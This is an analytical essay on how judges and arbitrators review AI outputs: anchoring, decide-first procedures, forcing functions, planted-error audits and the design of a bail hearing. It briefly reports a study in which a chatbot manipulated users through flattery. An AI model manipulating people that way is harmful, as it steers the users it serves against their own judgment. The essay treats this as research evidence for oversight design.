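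Consent means less when one side writes the contract. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend the system to consumer and employment disputes. Someone who clicks "accept" to open an account, or signs a standard contract to get a job, has hardly chosen an AI arbitrator the way two firms with lawyers can. At present, a party can decline the AI arbitrator when the other side files a claim, and that protection would be worth keeping.

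McCormack's stronger argument is about access. McCormack says that most small and medium-sized US businesses can't afford any legal help, and that a single dispute can ruin them. If the roofer would otherwise write off the $30,000, AI arbitration should be compared with getting no decision at all, rather than with an arbitrator who reads every page. Even if the correct award was $20,000 and the firm got only $15,000, it would be far better off than with no decision.

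That argument justifies tolerating more errors than a court would, but not hiding how many there are. There is little evidence yet on either side. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review covering the United Kingdom, found no study of how AI-assisted decisions affect the people in those cases.

Consent and access can also conflict. A contractor who knows that the roofer can't afford to sue has good reason to refuse a cheap and quick procedure. The system then helps only if an earlier contract commits the contractor to some form of arbitration and the roofer can afford ordinary arbitration. Making the AI procedure compulsory for small claims would reach many more of the people McCormack wants to help, but both sides would lose the freedom to refuse it, and that freedom is the AAA's best defence of the current system.

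## Having the judge decide before seeing the machine's answer

The roofer's arbitrator reads the machine's analysis and draft award before settling on a figure. The American Arbitration Association could reverse that order by having the arbitrator read the documents and write a provisional award, with a few sentences of reasons, before opening the draft. The arbitrator would then compare the two, confirm or change the first figure, and explain why.

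Suppose the arbitrator has written down $20,000 because the site diary shows two weeks of blocked scaffolding, and then sees that the machine's draft award is $10,000. The arbitrator checks the diary again because the figures differ, and easily finds the machine's mistake. An arbitrator who read the draft first might never have noticed anything to disagree with.

Deciding first should weaken anchoring under either of the main theories of how it works. One theory is that anchors bring one-sided facts to mind, in which case it helps that the arbitrator has already gone through the facts before the number appears. The other is that anchors distort the sense of what counts as a large sum, and by then the arbitrator has already chosen a sum. The machine's number will still have some influence, because the arbitrator makes the final choice with it in view.

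Deciding first protects the judge's view only from the machine's influence. A judge choosing a provisional sentence has still heard the prosecutor's demand, which can influence the choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list studies of court records that found judges biased against members of groups other than their own. The studies also found signs of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a refusal is due after several grants in a row.

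How much time a judge loses by deciding first depends on what the machine is for. A judge with a risk score has to read the file anyway, so writing down a first view may add only a minute or two. If the machine writes a summary or a draft, deciding first removes most of the benefit. If an arbitrator would spend three hours on the documents and one hour writing the award, a draft that arrives after the decision can save at most that hour of writing.

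### What the comparison reveals

Suppose a judge working alone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a program gets 75 right, and they disagree on 35. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the program must be right in 20 of those cases and the judge in 15. They agree on the other 65, and both are right in 55 of those and wrong in 10.

A judge who decides first can see which 35 cases the program answers differently and spend extra time on them. To do better than the program alone, the judge has to get more than 20 of the 35 (57 per cent) right. Settling them by coin toss would give a total of 72.5 right answers on average, fewer than always following the program.

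The comparison doesn't help with the 10 mistakes that the judge and the machine share. It may even do harm in those cases, because a judge whose written view matches the machine's will probably feel surer of it.

### Experiments on timing

Many public bodies use the opposite order. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and an official then clicks one button to confirm the rating or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the program only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. High agreement does not prove that officials are deferring to the program, but nobody can tell whether they are, because they never have to state a view of their own.

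Agudo and colleagues imitated this arrangement with 150 Spanish adults recruited online. Each participant read about a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An AI system then gave the wrong assessment. Seventy-six participants saw this assessment before judging the defendant, and 74 judged first. Across this experiment and a second, preregistered one, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before judging.

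The AI in the first experiment gave wrong advice, so any procedure that made people ignore it would have looked good. An earlier bail experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, is more informative because the algorithm was only sometimes wrong. Participants who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing the algorithm's figure were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or never saw it.

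*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, is the best-known study of "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick thinking and make people reason. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less. They still sometimes accepted wrong answers when they would have been right on their own. People also disliked the steps that worked best, and the steps most helped those who already enjoyed effortful thinking. In court, the procedure could therefore be least useful to judges who don't enjoy such thinking, even though they need it most.

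The order matters for summaries too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real Amazon products with an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, whereas the reviews had a similar influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. The result supports giving judges the key documents before the summary, although rating products on a five-point scale is very different from deciding a court case.

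### When the first view gets in the way

None of these experiments on when to show people the AI's answer tested judges. The closest evidence from legal professionals comes from a 2025 study by Wojciechowski and others, which involved no machine and is described in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026). Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople read simplified versions of six real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Some rated it twice, first halfway through, after reading only one side's evidence, and again at the end. Having to give the first rating changed the final one, although everyone had read the same evidence by then.

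Deciding first might lead judges to give the machine's answer more weight, although the obvious fear is that they will cling to what they have written. In related experiments, people who had rated a negative advertisement then rated a positive one more positively than people who had not rated the first. If judges react in the same way, a commissioner who has written "release" might give a high risk score more weight than they otherwise would. The Polish participants were also influenced most by whichever evidence came last, and a judge who decides first sees the machine's answer last.

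Other evidence suggests that judges may stick to their first view. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI advice on triage more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched expert judgment. A judge with a similar habit would accept the program's answer when it agreed with the judge's first view and dismiss it when it didn't. It is not yet known which tendency is stronger among judges using AI, and a court should record judges' revisions to find out.

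Courts can reduce the risk that judges will stubbornly keep their first view by making that view provisional and private, such as a line typed into a form. A judge can then change it without the embarrassment of reversing a decision announced in open court.

### Other procedures

Deciding first is one of several ways to keep a reviewer thinking. Each targets a different error.

| Procedure | Error it targets | What it leaves untouched |
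|---|---|---|
| Show the output only on request | Anchoring in cases the judge would decide well alone | Confident mistakes, since a judge who feels sure won't ask |
| Ask for the best argument against the machine's answer | One-sided thinking once the answer is in view | Facts missing from both the file and the output |
| Require reasons for following as well as for departing | Following because it is less work | Stock reasons that the judge pastes in |
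| Plant known errors to test reviewers | Lapses in checking | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Use a second reader | One person's slips | Mistakes that both readers share |
| Audit a random sample | Careless signing, and patterns across many cases | Harm already done in the audited cases |

The second procedure has some experimental support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The paper cites evidence that making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, though people found such steps frustrating. A court could have a language model write the counter-argument, but the judge would then have a second fluent text to check.

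If officials must give reasons only when they disagree with the machine, busy ones have an incentive to agree. In Allegheny County, for example, workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the program's "mandatory" label. Requiring reasons whether officials agree or disagree removes that incentive, but having to write them may not make people think harder.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance through flattery. They went along with its steering 71.7 per cent of the time. A second program that warned them at the right moment cut this to 53.7 per cent, but the same warning had no detectable benefit when people had to write a reply to it. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. *AI Watchdog* suggests that writing the reply may have distracted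 people from the chatbot's message or led them to justify a choice they had already made, but it did not test either explanation.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study of mental health emergencies in which forcing steps failed to reduce the effect of a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that such steps may sometimes make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts. The favourable results of 2021 now look less general. A judge who has to fill in six boxes for every order will soon do it without thinking.

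A court can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some deliberately. If reviewers find 28 of 40, they catch about 70 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Airport security staff face a similar test when software adds images of weapons to their X-ray screens. A court can hardly do this in live cases, because it would be giving a judge false information about a real person, and that information could still influence the judge even if it were quickly corrected. Using closed cases avoids this problem, but judges who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

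A second reader helps most when working independently. Seeing the machine's draft and the first judge's signature may make the second reader more likely to agree. Knowing that someone else will check can also make the first reader careless, which may have happened in the chambers whose unreviewed drafts became court orders.

### Explanations and the form of the answer

Explaining the machine's reasoning to judges may be gentler than requiring them to decide first, but it may not help them spot a bad argument, because a fluent model can write a plausible case for a mistake. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, largely because they followed more of the wrong ones, and their accuracy barely changed.

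Giving people less explanation may work better. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts, each with a suggested solution. Partial explanations, which left them some of the work, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Unlike a criminal sentence, however, a path through a network has a correct answer that a person can check in seconds.

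*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) examined bias in parole decisions instead. Forty-eight people without specialist training decided cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions showed less bias by sex and ethnicity with the recommendations and chart than without any help. However, the researchers had deliberately balanced the recommendations, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone. Most of the improvement probably came from the balanced recommendations, and a court can't assume that the system it buys will be fair.

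The wording of the output may matter as much as any explanation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A court could easily apply this by printing a risk score without the words "cash bail recommended".

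### Braswell's checkpoints

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, wants AI tools to prompt judges with questions before giving them answers. *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) argues that a ruling rests on dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which brief to read first and which facts deserve attention. Judges seldom notice these choices, and current AI tools hide them further by turning the file into a polished answer in seconds.

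Under the proposal, the program would ask the judge to frame the issue, then display that framing beside the parties' versions. A judge whose wording closely matches one party's brief would have reason to wonder why. The program would also record the judge's tentative view after a first reading and show it again later, point out facts the judge seems to be assuming, and look for patterns across the judge's earlier decisions.

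These checkpoints test the judge's first view as well as protecting it from the machine, so they can catch errors in that view that simple decide-first procedures miss. But the program chooses which assumptions to question, and that choice can also steer the judge. Dominguez Braswell recognises this and suggests that the program should ask questions rather than state conclusions, and stay within the parties' submissions. Dominguez Braswell also warns that a bad checkpoint could harden a first instinct, and that any record of judges' private leanings would need the same protection as their notes. Nobody has yet tested the design. Thomson Reuters, which published the article, sells legal software and could run a trial.

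Fikret Erkan's 2026 safeguard model addresses the same problem more generally. Stephens, in *When the Algorithm Takes the Bench*, summarises its four layers: a review of whether a system is compatible with constitutional rights, transparency requirements, clear responsibility for errors, and "behavioral integrity controls" to prevent automation bias. The last layer calls for training and for protocols under which judges consider a recommendation alongside their own reasoning. A judge could satisfy that wording by reading the recommendation first and reasoning afterwards, so the layer would be stronger if it specified the order.

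### Making checks cheaper

A judge is more likely to check a summary if checking takes seconds. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people without legal training read judgments by linking each AI-generated explanation to the passage it is based on. Sixteen readers in China completed tasks faster with the tool than with an ordinary PDF, and reported less effort and better understanding. But their scores on comprehension questions did not reliably improve.

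A judge would benefit from reading faster with the same comprehension. But readers who wrongly feel that they understand more may stop checking too early. The links, like the citations in the AAA's draft awards, are also less useful for finding what the program left out.

### What UK judges would not delegate

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held hour-long focus groups with twelve UK judges, including five members of the Supreme Court, for *Interacting with AI at Work* (2025). The judges regarded the final evaluation of a case as human work. They also would not let AI establish the facts at trial, because these may depend on who is telling the truth. One was happy, though, for it to set out settled facts on appeal. Several distinguished between kinds of case. One could imagine a cheap AI tool settling a £500 dispute over a used car, but not deciding whether to send someone to prison or take children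 into care.

The judges worried about losing skills. One feared that "humans never go into the source documents", and so never come across the page that doesn't fit. But another said it would save a tenth of their time if AI read the paperwork and suggested the right answer. Seeing the AI's answer before forming their own is the order most likely to anchor judges, and the remark shows how hard it will be to get them to give up the convenience. Only one of the twelve judges sat in a county court, where heavy caseloads make that convenience most tempting.

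In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter on the same discussions, a judge says that thinking a result through "in a human way" is a critical part of writing a judgment. This is a problem for the compromise in which a judge decides and AI then writes the reasons. A judge who struggles to justify a result may realise that it is wrong, but a language model will easily produce reasons for it. Judges could keep part of this check by writing a few sentences of reasons before asking for the draft.

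### One bail hearing

In a hypothetical case, a county's bail commissioner gets a risk score with public weights, as Dane County's does. Police have arrested a 23-year-old man for breaking a shop window. His risk of missing court is scored at 5 out of 6, partly because the records show two missed hearings.

1. The clerk gives the commissioner and both lawyers the facts that the program used, without the score. The defence lawyer points out that the man missed one hearing because he was in custody in another county. The clerk corrects the record and runs the calculation again.
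2. The lawyers argue about bail. None of them has seen the score, so it can't influence what they ask for.
3. The commissioner privately records a provisional decision (release on a signature bond), a 20 per cent estimate that the man will miss court, the main reason (a steady job), and the strongest fact against release (the other missed hearing).
4. The clerk shows everyone the corrected score, now 4, with no recommendation. Each lawyer has a minute to respond.
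5. The commissioner confirms or changes the decision and gives a reason either way. Here the man gets his signature bond, and the commissioner adds text-message reminders because of the remaining missed hearing.
6. The court stores both decisions securely. For one hearing in twenty, a second commissioner later decides from the file and a recording that stops before step 4, without knowing the score or the result.

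Besides catching mistakes, showing the facts first gives a better idea, from the record, of how much the score influences the judge. If the judge had learned of the missed hearings and the score together, a change of mind at step 5 might have been a reasonable response to the hearings. Because the judge already knows about the hearings, the main new information is the score and the lawyers' comments on it.

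The extra steps might add four minutes to each hearing, or 80 minutes over a day of 20 hearings. A court could save time by skipping the lawyers' responses whenever the commissioner and the score agree, but those responses are the last chance to catch a mistake the two share. Fitting the steps into the existing timetable would also be risky. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make it more common, but seemed to make its effects worse.

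### The data a court would need

The court should compare this procedure with the usual one, in which everyone sees the score at the start. Alternating the two case by case could blur the difference, because a commissioner who gets used to forming a first view may do so in every hearing. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a related problem, in which judges respond more to a score the more often they see one. Randomly assigning each week to one procedure would reduce this carry-over, though habits could still last into the next week.

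For each hearing, the court would record the first decision (if there is one), the score, the final decision, the reason and the time taken. The score adds little if commissioners almost never revise their first decision, but that decision is a formality if they switch to match the score whenever they disagree with it. The court can't observe careful thought directly, because, as Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, there is no simple way to measure how engaged a decision-maker is.

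*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four measures to assess whether people rely on advice appropriately: how often they follow right advice, override right advice, follow wrong advice and override wrong advice. A bail court can't calculate all four because of the selective-labels problem.

The court could compare new offences under the two procedures, but that would take a very large trial. It would need about 7,500 cases under each procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of new offences from 27 to 25 per cent. Dane County's whole trial had fewer than 5,000 cases. One of the UK judges imagined a similar experiment, giving half of all judges AI help and comparing how often the two groups' decisions went to appeal. Another participant objected that "you'd have to have 500 years to generate enough data".

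Factual errors are much easier to study, because an auditor can check a fact such as a missed hearing against the original record. Suppose hearings now catch half of the errors in the program's facts, and the new procedure raises this to 70 per cent. About 90 faulty records under each procedure would give the same chance of detecting the improvement. If one record in ten is faulty, as with Maryland's sentencing worksheets, that means 900 hearings under each. A county with 40 bail hearings a week could finish in about 45 weeks, or somewhat longer because hearings in the same week tend to be similar.
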